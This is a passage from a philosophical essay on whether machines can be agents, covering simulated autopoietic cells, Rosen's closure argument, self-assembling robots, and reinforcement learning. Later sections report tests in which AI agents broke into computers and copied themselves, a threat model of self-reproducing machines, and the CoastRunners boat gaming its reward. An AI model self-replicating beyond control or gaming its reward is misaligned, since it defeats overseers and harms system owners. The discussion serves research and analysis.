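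The answer is only partial because organisms do not always act to stay alive. DiFrisco and Gawne describe *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. Males kept apart from females lived longer. The males that mate fail by the norm of self-maintenance, though they may do very well by the norm of leaving descendants. Defenders of intrinsic norms could include reproduction among an organism's goals, but they would need a separate argument for why that goal is also the animal's own, since an animal that dies of mating is not maintaining itself by mating.

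The two accounts would differ more clearly over a cell built from scratch. It would have no evolutionary past, so on DiFrisco and Gawne's account its search for sugar could not be an adaptation, and it would have no goals. On the organizational account it would need sugar just as much as *E. coli* does, and its search would succeed or fail by whether it met that need. The organizational account seems more natural here, since the cell's need would not depend on its ancestry. Still, this shows at most that the concept of an intrinsic norm picks out something real, not that biologists need the concept. For Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, an adequate account must both find a place for agency among physical causes and show that explanations cannot do without it.

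The evidence that the concept of agency is useful is modest so far. Bourrat and Barron (2026) conclude in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something might function, but they also see risks in what such explanations leave out. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter favour the concept but think it still needs a proper theory. Potter would begin by finding ways to measure different dimensions of agency.

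If DiFrisco and Gawne are right, Soto and Sonnenschein can no longer use the bacterium as their model agent. A bacterium would still produce itself and a computer would not, but this difference would no longer make the bacterium an agent, and the case against machine agency would have to be about minds. If the defenders are right, the bacterium remains a fair standard for minimal agency, and a machine would have to continually remake the parts its own activity depends on, as the bacterium does.

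## A cell simulated on a computer

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who named self-production, illustrated it with a computer program. Their 1974 paper with Ricardo Uribe, *Autopoiesis*, describes a simulated cell whose membrane forms around a catalyst and closes again after it breaks. Soto and Sonnenschein object that AI systems do not maintain themselves. The simulated cell appears to do so, so it helps to show whether their objection holds for all software or only for the systems engineers happen to build.

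### The rules of the model

The model is a two-dimensional grid on which particles move at random. Substrate is the raw material, a few catalysts turn it into links, and links are the building blocks of the membrane. There are three reactions:

- Composition: catalyst + 2 substrate → catalyst + link
- Bonding: neighbouring links join into a chain
- Disintegration: link → 2 substrate

Varela (1997) recalls in *Patterns of Life* that the chains spontaneously closed into loops. Substrate crosses such a loop easily, but links hardly ever do and catalysts never do. A loop that closes around a catalyst therefore becomes something like a cell. Substrate comes in, the catalyst turns it into links, and the links pile up because they rarely get out. When a link in the loop disintegrates, there is a good chance that a spare one will drift into the gap and bond there. The program contains only rules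 for how a particle behaves beside certain neighbours, with no instruction to build or repair a cell.

*Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* (von Kamp, 2002) describes the mechanics of a later version of the model. The grid wraps around at its edges, and each position holds one particle or a hole. Particles move by swapping places with a random neighbour. A link can bond with at most two others and stops moving once it has bonded. Substrate crosses the membrane by entering a link on one side and leaving it on the other.

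### The rule that nobody had published

In the 1990s Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, tried to rebuild the program. McMullin (1997) reviewed the published algorithm and found significant discrepancies between it and the results printed alongside it. McMullin then wrote a new program that kept only the general chemistry. The cell still needed an extra rule, which McMullin and Varela (1997) report finding in unpublished source code for an early version of the model. They call the rule chain-based bond inhibition, and the 1974 paper had not mentioned it.

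The rule keeps free links near an existing chain from bonding with one another. Without it, the links inside a cell tend to stick together, and since bonded links cannot move, few or none are left to fill a gap. Composition, bonding and disintegration were therefore not enough to produce a self-repairing cell, though for more than twenty years anyone who relied on the published description would have believed they were. McMullin and Varela conclude that researchers should publish the complete code of such models along with a summary of the results.

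The discovery also affects how much credit the simulated cell deserves for repairing itself. Its self-repair depends on a particular law of its artificial chemistry, which people wrote, but a bacterium also relies on chemical laws it didn't make, such as those that cause lipids to form membranes in water. The missing rule shows that self-repair is harder to get than the 1974 paper suggested, but not that the programmers do the repairing.

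### Does the simulated cell produce itself?

The simulated cell makes the links that form its membrane, but it does not make its catalyst. Nothing in the cell could replace the catalyst, so the cell lacks the closure that *E. coli* has. It resembles a bacterium whose host supplies an essential enzyme, except that the simulated cell's catalyst never wears out.

Varela, Maturana and Uribe seem to have anticipated the difficulty. To pass the six-point test for autopoiesis in their paper, a system must, among other things, have an identifiable boundary produced by its own components. The last point requires the system to produce all its other components too, except permanent elements that the production needs. Von Kamp objects that this exception contradicts the circularity at the core of the definition. He seems to be right, since an exception for whatever the system cannot make would let a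 great many machines pass the test.

His second objection concerns the gaps. While the membrane is broken there is no closed boundary, only an open chain that a human observer sees as a damaged cell, and nobody can predict whether it will close again. This standard is strict, and a biologist would hardly apply it to a cell with a brief leak. McMullin later raised a separate doubt, that two neighbouring cells would tend to merge and lose their separate identities. Von Kamp concludes that the cells of the original model are not autopoietic. He then changed the rules so that cells keep their membranes intact, grow and divide, and counts those cells as autopoietic. The defects are therefore specific to the original program, and better rules can remove them.

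Even a simulated cell without these defects might not be a minimal agent. The asymmetry condition requires an agent to change how it interacts with its surroundings, and the cell in the basic model does very little of this. It cannot move, and its membrane lets in substrate at whatever rate the grid supplies it. The simulated bacteria of Egbert and colleagues swim according to the state of their metabolism, so a programmer could presumably combine the two models. It is harder to say whether the result would be an agent or only depict one.

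### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Johannes Jaeger, who works in the philosophy department of the University of Vienna, thinks that a computer simulation of a cell would only depict one. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he reaches much the same conclusion as Soto and Sonnenschein, but he argues about algorithms in general, based on three differences between algorithms and organisms.

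Organisms and algorithms differ in where their goals come from. An organism's basic goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. Someone has to write an algorithm's instructions, choose its data and decide what it should optimize, so in Jaeger's view an algorithm acts on behalf of a real agent or does not act at all. He thinks machine learning merely hides this dependence on people. A language model learns much that nobody explicitly taught it, but people still set it the task of finding patterns in text to continue a phrase.

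Another is the separation of software from hardware. Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation consists of a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of rules. Because the tape can also hold the table, the same machine can run any program, which is why engineers keep software and hardware separate. A cell has no such division. Its genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding into the right shape, which the genes do not specify and which depends on conditions the whole cell maintains. An algorithm does not make any part of the processor that runs it. According to Jaeger, putting the algorithm in a robot does not help, because people also have to supply the sensors and motors. People can store a program, erase it and load it again without harming it, whereas a cell has to keep using energy to exist.

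The remaining difference is between what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a defined starting point, goal and set of possible steps between them. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to find out what matters before they can solve anything. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this for itself, because a program needs a defined range of possibilities to search for relevant features, and whoever defines that range has already decided what is relevant.

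Jaeger's account of where goals come from fits a program that someone has told to maximize a score much better than it fits the simulated cell. Nobody gave the cell a target. The programmers wrote rules for particles, and the repair follows from those rules. They may well have picked rules that would lead to repair, but JCVI-syn3.0's need for sugar is its own even though people picked its genes.

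Jaeger seems to confuse the program with what it simulates when he makes his point about small worlds. The program has the entire grid in memory, but a link in the membrane responds only to its neighbours, and the simulated cell has no access to the rest of the grid. *E. coli* does not work out for itself what is relevant either. Evolution settled which chemicals its receptors respond to, and Jaeger himself describes the bacterium's ability to tell nutrients from toxins as an evolved mechanism. If an inherited solution counts as coping with a large world, it is not obvious why a programmer's solution could not count too.

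The argument about hardware is more persuasive, although the part about storage proves little, because living cells can be stored too. Laboratories freeze bacteria and thaw them years later. But the simulated cell makes no part of the computer, and adding a thousand more reactions to the program would not change that.

### What Jaeger concedes, and von Neumann's automaton

Jaeger grants that a program can emulate self-producing dynamics. One of his examples is the self-reproducing automaton that the mathematician John von Neumann devised in the 1940s. *The death of artificial life* describes von Neumann's first version, a thought experiment about a mechanical creature in a pond full of the parts it is made from. Von Neumann and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam then turned to an abstract grid of squares, each of which changes state according to the states of its neighbours.

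The automaton on this grid contains a constructor, a copying device and a tape that describes both. The constructor reads the tape and builds a second constructor and copying device. The original copying device then duplicates the tape and attaches the duplicate to the new machine, which can do the same. Von Neumann used the tape twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy, because otherwise the description would have had to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Cells use DNA in the same two ways. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* recounts how Christopher Langton later produced much simpler loops that copy themselves by dropping the requirement that the automaton be able to compute anything computable.

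Replication is not the same as self-production. Von Neumann's automaton makes another automaton but does not renew its own parts, which never wear out. A mule, by contrast, replaces its own cells throughout its life but normally cannot have offspring. Varela likewise leaves reproduction out of the minimal organization of life. He argues that only an individual can reproduce, so individuality comes first logically, though not necessarily historically.

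Jaeger concedes more than von Neumann's example alone would suggest. He also mentions formal systems in which operations rewrite the rules of the program, and says that these can capture the circular dynamics of closure. But he says that none of the AI methods in use when he wrote had this kind of organization. He also thinks, following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete.

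### Rosen's three mappings

Rosen began in the late 1950s to describe organisms by what produces what, leaving out the chemical details. He called the result an (M,R)-system, for metabolism and repair. It contains three mappings, which are rules that turn one thing into another:

f(a) = b (metabolism)
Φ(b) = f (repair)
β(f) = Φ (replication)

Here f stands for the cell's enzymes, which turn nutrients a into products b. Enzymes wear out, so a repair process Φ makes new ones from those products. The repair process wears out too, and β renews it. Rosen called this last step replication, although it is not cell division.

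Something now has to renew β, and something else has to renew that. Rosen stopped the regress by letting b act as β. This is possible if each available repair process would make a different f from b, because b and f together then determine which Φ the cell needs. The system now contains a producer for every mapping, and Rosen called such a system closed to efficient causation, after Aristotle's term for whatever brings a thing about. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) explain in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* that, in chemical terms, the organism has to generate the catalysts it needs. The 1974 cell does not meet this requirement, which they regard as uncontroversial.

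They regard Rosen's next claim, that no computer can simulate a system closed in this way, as much more contentious. His argument is roughly that a program has to specify an operation before carrying it out. Specifying f requires Φ, and specifying Φ requires β. But β is b, which only f produces. Logicians call a definition impredicative if it defines a thing in terms of a collection that includes that thing. Louie, a defender of Rosen, holds that impredicative models have an ambiguity that computation forbids, so we can't learn about an organism's key properties from a computer's imitation of it.

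### The reply in lambda calculus

In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) express closure in a computable form, which Rosen thought impossible. They use the lambda calculus, a formal language from the 1930s in which functions can take other functions as inputs and return functions. It can express exactly what a Turing machine can compute. In another version of the paper, *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus*, they conclude that there is no obstacle in principle to simulating closure, since it can be expressed in this language.

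A toy example illustrates why circular definitions need not be a problem. Let K(x) be the function that returns x whatever its input is, and define

f = K(b)
Φ = K(f)
b = K(Φ)

Then f(a) = b, Φ(b) = f and b(f) = Φ, so all three of Rosen's equations hold, with b in the role of β. The three functions are defined in terms of one another, but a programmer can write them in three lines because each definition only has to refer to the next function, not run it first. Substituting gives f = K(K(K(f))), which has a solution because, by a standard theorem of the lambda calculus, every equation of the form x = F(x) does.

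A defender of Rosen could object that he stated his mappings in ordinary set theory, which does not allow functions to contain themselves like this. That would be a reason to choose different mathematics, but it would not show that cells do anything a computer cannot simulate. The toy example also shows that the equations are easy to satisfy. Its functions ignore their inputs and never wear out, and nobody would call them alive.

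Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, traces the weakness in Rosen's proof to two assumptions, that a model of a living system can leave out time and that it can leave out material. Once the model includes time, the circular dependence becomes a sequence. Each hour's enzymes come from the previous hour's repair process, f_(t+1) = Φ_t(b_t), which a computer can calculate one step at a time. The assumption about material is a particular problem for Soto and Sonnenschein, who hold that an organism's functions are inseparable from its matter and so cannot comfortably rely on a proof that treats the organism as a pattern independent of matter.

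Even if Rosen were right, he would have shown only that programs cannot fully simulate organisms. Someone might still build a machine out of parts that renew one another, because the machine could have that organization without computing it. Mossio and colleagues show that closure can be expressed in computable form, but not that a computer running the expression produces itself, and they leave open whether closure captures everything relevant about living systems. Mossio later helped define the closure of constraints on which the organicists rely, so rejecting Rosen's proof evidently does not commit anyone to functionalism.

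Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands argue more generally, in *Strange (mental) machines*, that any process by which an organism consistently produces a response must be computable by a Turing machine. If so, a program could in principle reproduce the whole pattern of a bacterium's responses to its surroundings. But this would not show that the program is a living cell, since meteorologists can also simulate a storm without producing one.

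### Wetness and calculation

A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, however accurate the simulation is, because getting wet requires contact with water. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add. If someone enters 2 and 3, it returns 5, which is the actual sum. Adding requires only that outputs relate to inputs in the right way, and almost any material can preserve that relation.

Agency seems to involve both sorts of thing. Steering is like calculation, because a tiny boat with a real sensor and motor would climb the gradient even if a simulation of the signalling proteins of *E. coli* did the steering. Making a membrane is more like wetness, because the simulated cell produces no lipid and its repairs do nothing to keep the computer running. If agency only requires regulating behaviour, a simulation connected to the world might have it. If agency also requires self-production,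 whether the simulation could be an agent depends on whether the simulated cell produces anything.

A functionalist would say that it does. The links are physical states of the computer's memory, as real as anything else in the machine, and the membrane persists because other states keep replacing its parts. It doesn't need to contain lipid, just as an electronic calculator doesn't need the beads of an abacus. On this view, a simulation of a lipid cell can also be a real cell made of data, if its parts depend on one another in the right way. The biologist Thomas Ray, whom von Kamp quotes, went further and advised against copying organic life closely. He wanted to generate evolution in a form natural to the digital medium.

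The physicist Howard Pattee, whom von Kamp also quotes, gives the organicist answer that a realization of a thing can take its place, whereas a simulation only represents it, however lifelike it becomes. Varela, whose own simulation was the best-known example, agreed that simulations "can only be a help, not a reconstitution", and he predicted that functionalist approaches to life would fail. Yet he also wanted a definition of self-production that did not depend on particular materials and could cover living things that people might one day create. In *Computer Based Life*, Dorin (1996) similarly accepts that life requires chemical self-production in physical space, which casts doubt on whether anything inside a program can be alive.

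Pattee's distinction does not settle the matter by itself, because functionalists deny that the simulated cell is merely a representation. Bich and Arnellos offer the organicist a better argument in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, where they insist that self-producing systems are intrinsically unstable. A bacterium's enzymes and membranes break down on their own, and the bacterium has to work to repair them. The simulated cell needs repair because a programmer wrote a rule that removes links from its membrane. If the programmer deleted that rule, the membrane would last indefinitely without repair.

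The functionalist can correctly answer that the bacterium does not set the laws that govern it either, and that with different chemistry its membrane might not decay. Under the rules of the grid, the simulated cell does need new links and falls apart without them. The two sides disagree about what makes a need real. The functionalist thinks a need is real if it follows from the rules that govern the parts, whatever they are made of, while the organicist thinks it is real only if the physical thing that carries the pattern would itself fall apart if the need went unmet. Pattee thought that no experiment or proof could decide whether a computer can realize life, because the answer depends on how much of life's material one is willing to leave out of the definition.

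The organicist premise seems more plausible for the simulated cell. Intrinsic norms were supposed to explain how something could matter to a system without anyone deciding that it should, but here a programmer decided that there would be any decay at all. Still, the premise is about need, so someone who thinks agency consists in steering has little reason to accept it.

The premise also permits more than Soto and Sonnenschein's conclusion might suggest. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* makes the same distinction, since its account of metabolism allows artificial life made of biochemicals but not life inside a program. Chemists have made a rough physical counterpart of the 1974 cell. In a 1991 experiment that von Kamp describes, tiny droplets called reverse micelles floated in an oily liquid. Each held water inside a single layer of octanoate, a soap-like molecule. Permanganate in the water reacted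 with octanol in the layer where the two met, forming more octanoate, so the droplets grew until they became unstable and divided.

Some researchers have called such droplets alive. They are poor candidates for agency because, unlike bacteria, they cannot regulate how they interact with their surroundings. But they make their own boundaries out of real molecules, even though people set up the system, so the organicist objection to the simulated cell does not apply to them. Nor would it apply to a machine that rebuilt itself from real parts, since those parts would wear out whether or not anyone had programmed them to.

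## Robots that take parts from other robots

A machine that kept rebuilding itself from real parts would be a stronger candidate for agency than a cell on a grid. Engineers at Columbia University in New York have gone a short way towards building one, with robots that grow and replace a failed part by picking up pieces of other robots. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes the experiments and sets two rules for what counts as a robot metabolism. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with physical help only from robots made of the same components. It may take in only energy and material from outside, where "material" means robots or parts of robots.

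### How the robots grow

The basic part is a bar called a Truss Link. It weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. It contains two motors, a small computer with a wireless connection, and batteries. Each end holds a magnetic ball that turns freely until it attracts a nearby magnet, so links can join at almost any angle and several can meet at one point. A link detaches by contracting fully, which pulls the magnets back into their casings.

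A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. The main experiment began with six links on a sloping, carpeted track 3.9 metres long, with a seventh lying further down.

1. Three links joined into a triangle, and the other three into a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle and the star joined to make a diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges.
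4. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

Most of these stages of growth added an ability. A triangle can steer around things, and a tetrahedron can topple over onto obstacles that flat shapes cannot climb. With the stick, the tetrahedron went 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope because it stepped every 16 seconds instead of every 36, though each step covered less ground. But growth did not always make the robot faster. On the published figures, the triangle moved at about a quarter of the speed of a single link.

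To test repair, the researchers had a tetrahedron replace its walking stick. It toppled over twice to get into position and picked up a spare link after just over three minutes. The old stick then went through a programmed shutdown, which links also start when their batteries run low. It contracted, came loose and rolled away down the slope. In another test, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge and broke apart on landing. A triangle, a star and a diamond each recovered its shape at least once, but several attempts failed, some because links had rolled out of reach.

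One robot could also help to build another. A tetrahedron with a stick reached down through a slot, lifted a triangle and a star by the point where they met, and held them while they joined. After many changes to the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts.

### What people did

In every physical experiment, a person at a keyboard sent the links commands or started movement scripts that the researchers had written. The links had no cameras or other means of finding one another. The researchers had also used a simulation to find what sort of track would make the folding step possible. They then moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last change.

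Wyder and colleagues wanted to know how much of this could happen without an operator, so they simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the links received random commands. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of the runs, partly because the starting positions favoured it. No run produced a tetrahedron. They argue that more runs would eventually have produced one, and that the links could therefore "grow" even if they moved at random. That conclusion is generous, because a chance above zero may still be too small for any real robot to benefit from it.

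People also supplied the parts, including off-the-shelf motors, batteries and computers. The materials for each link cost more than 200 dollars. A link cannot recharge itself, and it cannot share its charge with a neighbour because the connectors carry no electricity. When a robot takes on a fresh link, it therefore gains a charged battery that only that link can use.

### Assembly without production

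Better software might make the operator unnecessary. The researchers plan to add sensors and have the robots learn their own movements, and the self-production claim does not imply that they will fail. But a robot that found and attached spare links by itself would still be assembling finished modules that it had not made.

That matters because the robot absorbs parts that already work, whereas the cell with the synthetic genome absorbs amino acids and builds enzymes out of them. The researchers liken their small set of modules to the 20 or so amino acids from which organisms build proteins, but a module, unlike an amino acid, already has a motor and a battery. The robot also uses each module as it is, whereas an animal has to break down its food before building tissue from it.

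A system can receive a finished part from outside and still be an agent. Someone with a transplanted kidney is as much an agent as before, because the rest of the body keeps the kidney alive. The robots don't maintain their links in a comparable way. Motor shafts and connectors sometimes worked loose during the experiments, and the robots had no way to tighten them.

It is also hard to say which robot is the individual. The paper describes the triangle as absorbing the star, but one could equally say that the star absorbs the triangle, because the robots make no membrane or other boundary that would settle the question. A structure also does not have to work to stay together, because the magnets hold it, and a link that belongs to no robot can lie on the carpet unharmed. The robot therefore seems to have no more at stake than the machine on a shelf with a flat battery.

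These experiments don't refute the self-production claim, but they help to separate self-maintenance from making hardware, which Soto and Sonnenschein conflate. The Columbia robots do a little maintenance, under human control, and make no hardware. A machine can grow and replace its parts without producing anything, even though both sound like marks of life.

### Copying a model to another computer

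A language model has no body to grow, but it can in principle do something that looks more like reproduction. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and a model that can operate a computer might copy that file to another machine and run it there.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests AI models for the skills they would need to replicate themselves. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, success on these tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* puts the rise at under 5 to over 60 per cent, and quotes the institute's caveat that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". One reason is that they have trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. At that time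 AISI had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

The tests covered component tasks in simplified settings, and the whole process can succeed much less often than its components do. If copying took four independent steps and each worked 60 per cent of the time, all four would work only about 13 per cent of the time.

In May 2026 the security lab Palisade Research reported that AI agents had broken into other computers in a test environment and left working copies of themselves there, some of which spread to further machines. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) gives a success rate of 81 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The best rate a year earlier was 6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. A security expert in Futurism's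 *Be Fruitful and Multiply* points out that the researchers had deliberately put weaknesses in the target computers, and that malicious software has been copying itself between computers for decades.

That last remark applies to agency as much as to security. Hardly anyone thinks that an ordinary computer worm is a genuine agent, so self-copying alone can't make a language model one. A bacterium produces a second membrane and a second set of ribosomes when it divides, but a model that copies itself produces no new chips. It only changes the contents of memory that other people made, and the copy runs on electricity that they pay for. The model resembles a virus in this respect, and Soto and Sonnenschein do not count a virus as an agent.

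A model with copies on a hundred computers outlasts the failure of any one of them, so a functionalist might answer that copying helps the model survive, since the model is the pattern and not the chip. But copying is replication of the kind von Neumann's automaton performs, and it renews nothing. A model that moved off a failing disk might be safe, but the disk would still be failing, just as a leaking roof still leaks after the tenant moves out.

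A program that spreads by copying itself can do damage whether or not it is an agent. But Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a 2025 preprint arguing that the danger depends far more on a system's autonomy, objectives and access to networks than on its ability to copy itself.

### What a machine would have to make

| Need | Robot made of Truss Links | Language model that copies itself | Self-producing machine |
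|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | People buy and install them | The other computer already has them | Makes its own chips and the equipment for making them |
| Power | People charge the batteries | The computer's owner pays for electricity | Captures energy and renews whatever captures it |
| Repair | Swaps one finished link for another | Moves elsewhere, or staff replace the failed part | Makes the replacement part |

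Chips are probably the hardest of these. The equipment in a chip factory wears out too, so a closed loop would have to include the machines that make that equipment, and the machines that make those machines. With present technology, the smallest system that could produce all its own electronics might be an entire automated industry.

Closure alone would not make such an industry an agent. Soto and Sonnenschein regard ecosystems as complex systems that contain agents but are not agents themselves. Wyder and colleagues, who doubt that human engineers will be able to maintain ever more robots, hope for a "self-sustaining robot ecology", which might likewise not be an agent. Its machines would sustain one another, but the whole might have no clear boundary and no way of regulating its interactions with its surroundings. An engineer who wanted a self-producing agent would do better to look for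 a body with far simpler parts, which a machine of modest size could make for itself.

### Hossaini's case for watching energy

Soto and Sonnenschein's paper appeared alongside two others that take the possibility of machine agency more seriously as a practical matter. One is Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI*. Hossaini thinks a machine that seeks energy and reproduces, however stupid, is a nearer danger than superintelligence (a machine far cleverer than any person), which many people who worry about AI fear.

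Hossaini argues that intelligence by itself does not make anything act. Like Soto and Sonnenschein, he traces action to the need to stay alive, and he adds that information alone cannot meet that need. DNA outside a cell decays, however good the instructions it carries. Evolution accordingly produced agents long before it produced intelligent ones. One of his examples of what simple machines can do is a crude robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects with a small neural network. He thinks that if a machine like that could also make its own replacements, it might spread like the zebra mussel, an invasive shellfish, and do widespread harm without any intelligence.

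He proposes technical standards that would restrict machines' ability to draw energy directly from their surroundings. Digital systems should be audited for unexplained energy consumption, and methods from epidemiology should help contain whatever turns up. He also suggests searching the internet for agents that have emerged by accident, much as astronomers search for signals from aliens. He admits that nobody has a framework for judging whether machines could evolve in this way.

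These proposals have the advantage that an inspector can measure a machine's energy use but not its motives. However, the restriction on gathering energy seems to target the wrong thing, because Hossaini wrongly equates it with a restriction on self-production. A strict rule would cover a solar-powered weather station, which draws energy from its surroundings but makes nothing. It would miss a language model that copied itself between computers plugged into the mains. A limit on machines that manufacture their own working parts would be closer to his concern. The audits look more useful, because a running copy of a model consumes electricity and might show up as an unexplained load. They could not reveal whether the copy had spread by itself or a thief had put it there.

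The self-copying tests also complicate Hossaini's ranking of the dangers. He expected machines to reproduce without needing to be intelligent, as ordinary malware does, but the recent gains in self-copying have come from language models, whose success rose steeply as they became more capable. He mainly fears machines that harvest energy and build their own successors, and neither the Columbia robots nor the copied models come close to that.

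### The Nobles' condition

In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (2025), Raymond Noble, of University College London, and Denis Noble, an Oxford physiologist, hold that an agent uses randomness to produce something new and then selects what suits its purpose. Their model is the immune system. When an unfamiliar germ invades, certain cells greatly increase the rate of mutation in the small stretch of DNA that shapes their antibodies. These random mutations produce many antibody shapes, and the body keeps those that fit the germ well enough.

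They suggest that choice works in the same way. An animal with a problem generates possible responses partly at random, compares them with the problem and acts on one that fits. This would explain how a choice can be both rational and unpredictable, since the animal chooses a response because it fits, but nobody can predict which responses chance will produce. They call the account speculative and idealized. They add that organisms use chance at every level, from the channels in cell membranes to social life, where a buffalo and a lion must each guess what the other will do.

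In their view, adding randomness to a program would not be enough. A program that rolls a die at a certain point is still a tool, because people put the die there. This seems right about the die, but the random commands in the Truss Link simulation are a slightly better candidate than the die, because the magnets preserved some of the structures that chance produced. Still, nothing in the simulated robot compared those structures with a problem it had to solve.

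Evolutionary algorithms, which engineers have used for decades, are a harder case for the theory. They make random changes to a design, test the results and keep the versions that do best. This is harnessed chance, and the steps come in much the same order as in the immune system. Noble and Noble could reply that people wrote the program and chose the test. The first point does not disqualify the program, because immune cells did not invent their method of mutation either. They inherited it. The second point is a better objection, but it repeats the evaluator claim and would apply just as well to a program that used no randomness.

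Their other reply would be that the algorithm uses chance at only one level. They insist that an artificial agent would need the whole multi-level process, but they don't explain how many levels are enough or why one is too few. The random tumbles of *E. coli* show how much chance at a single level can achieve, and a small boat with a random-number generator could search in the same way. The bacterium's chemistry is noisy at other levels too, but we would need a reason to think that this extra noise makes it an agent.

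A later essay, *Water, not silicon, has to be the basis of true AI*, offers a reason of sorts. Noble and Noble point out that water constantly jostles the molecules in a cell, whereas the atoms in a silicon crystal merely vibrate in place. They doubt that any number of random-number routines could make up the difference. The contrast is real, and engineers work to stop small fluctuations from affecting what a digital chip does. But a computer can also take random numbers from physical noise in a circuit, so chance can affect what it does, though not in every working part at once. Having chance in every part may make organisms more flexible, but the 2009 definition of agency does not mention randomness, and a bacterium would not obviously stop being an agent if someone could predict its next tumble.

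Harnessed chance and self-production are therefore separate requirements. An evolutionary algorithm arguably harnesses chance to some degree but does not produce itself, while a cell does both. Noble and Noble say that building a system with the full process would be difficult but "not impossible", and that if someone built one, people would have to ask whether it was alive. They see no threat of agency in AI as people now conceive it, but they want careful regulation before research produces a non-human agent, "if indeed that is possible".

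Soto and Sonnenschein endorse Hossaini and the Nobles' call for regulation, but they worry about what people may do with AI. Hossaini and the Nobles also want to guard against the arrival of a machine agent, which makes sense only if they regard the question as open in practice. They could still think a machine agent unlikely, since one can take precautions against something unlikely if it would be bad enough. But a rule against creating a machine agent has to specify what would count as one. Hossaini at least proposes something to measure, whereas the Nobles' condition gives a laboratory no way to tell how close it is to creating one.

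## Systems trained and tested against a score

Soto and Sonnenschein claim that because people judge whether an AI system has succeeded, the goals it appears to have are really the people's goals. This evaluator claim is easiest to check on systems that engineers train or test against an explicit score, because anyone can compare the score with what the engineers wanted and what the system did.

### What a reward does

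Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives a description of its situation, known as the state, and produces an action. The environment then supplies a new state and a reward, a number that marks how well the program has done. The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game, with later rewards usually counting for slightly less:

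G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because chance often affects what happens, the aim of training is a policy with a high expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

Suppose a program controls a character in a game. At the start, the character can eat a berry, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or cross a bridge, which earns nothing. On the far side, it can eat a melon, which earns 10 points and ends the game. With γ = 0.9, eating the berry has a return of 1, and crossing the bridge to eat the melon has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If half of all melons were rotten and earned nothing, the expected return of crossing would fall to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, still higher than the berry's.

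The program does not know any of this at first, and crossing the bridge earns nothing by itself. A common method called Q-learning, which Butlin (2022) describes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate some way towards correcting this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. In this example, all estimates start at zero and each correction covers half the error. On the first trip over the bridge, the estimate for crossing stays at 0, and eating the melon raises the estimate for melons to 5. On the second trip, the melon estimate makes the error for crossing 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for crossing rises to 2.25, which is already more than the berry can ever yield.

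The training method does not favour melons, and it would produce a berry-eater if the designer made the berry worth 20 points. In the usual arrangement, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe it in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, a designer turns a goal into a reward function and the program learns to maximize the reward. They also point out that some goals cannot be expressed this way. Someone may think that a walk on the beach and a good breakfast cannot be compared, but a reward function has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Ordinary rewards also cannot capture certain attitudes to risk.

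The engineers often take the reward from another source, such as the score of an existing game or people's ratings of a language model's answers. In all these cases the standard comes from people, as the evaluator claim implies, though not always from the people who want the result.

### A boat that never finished and a runner that missed the coin

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, December 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The program found a lagoon where its boat could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although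 the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without needing to finish the race.

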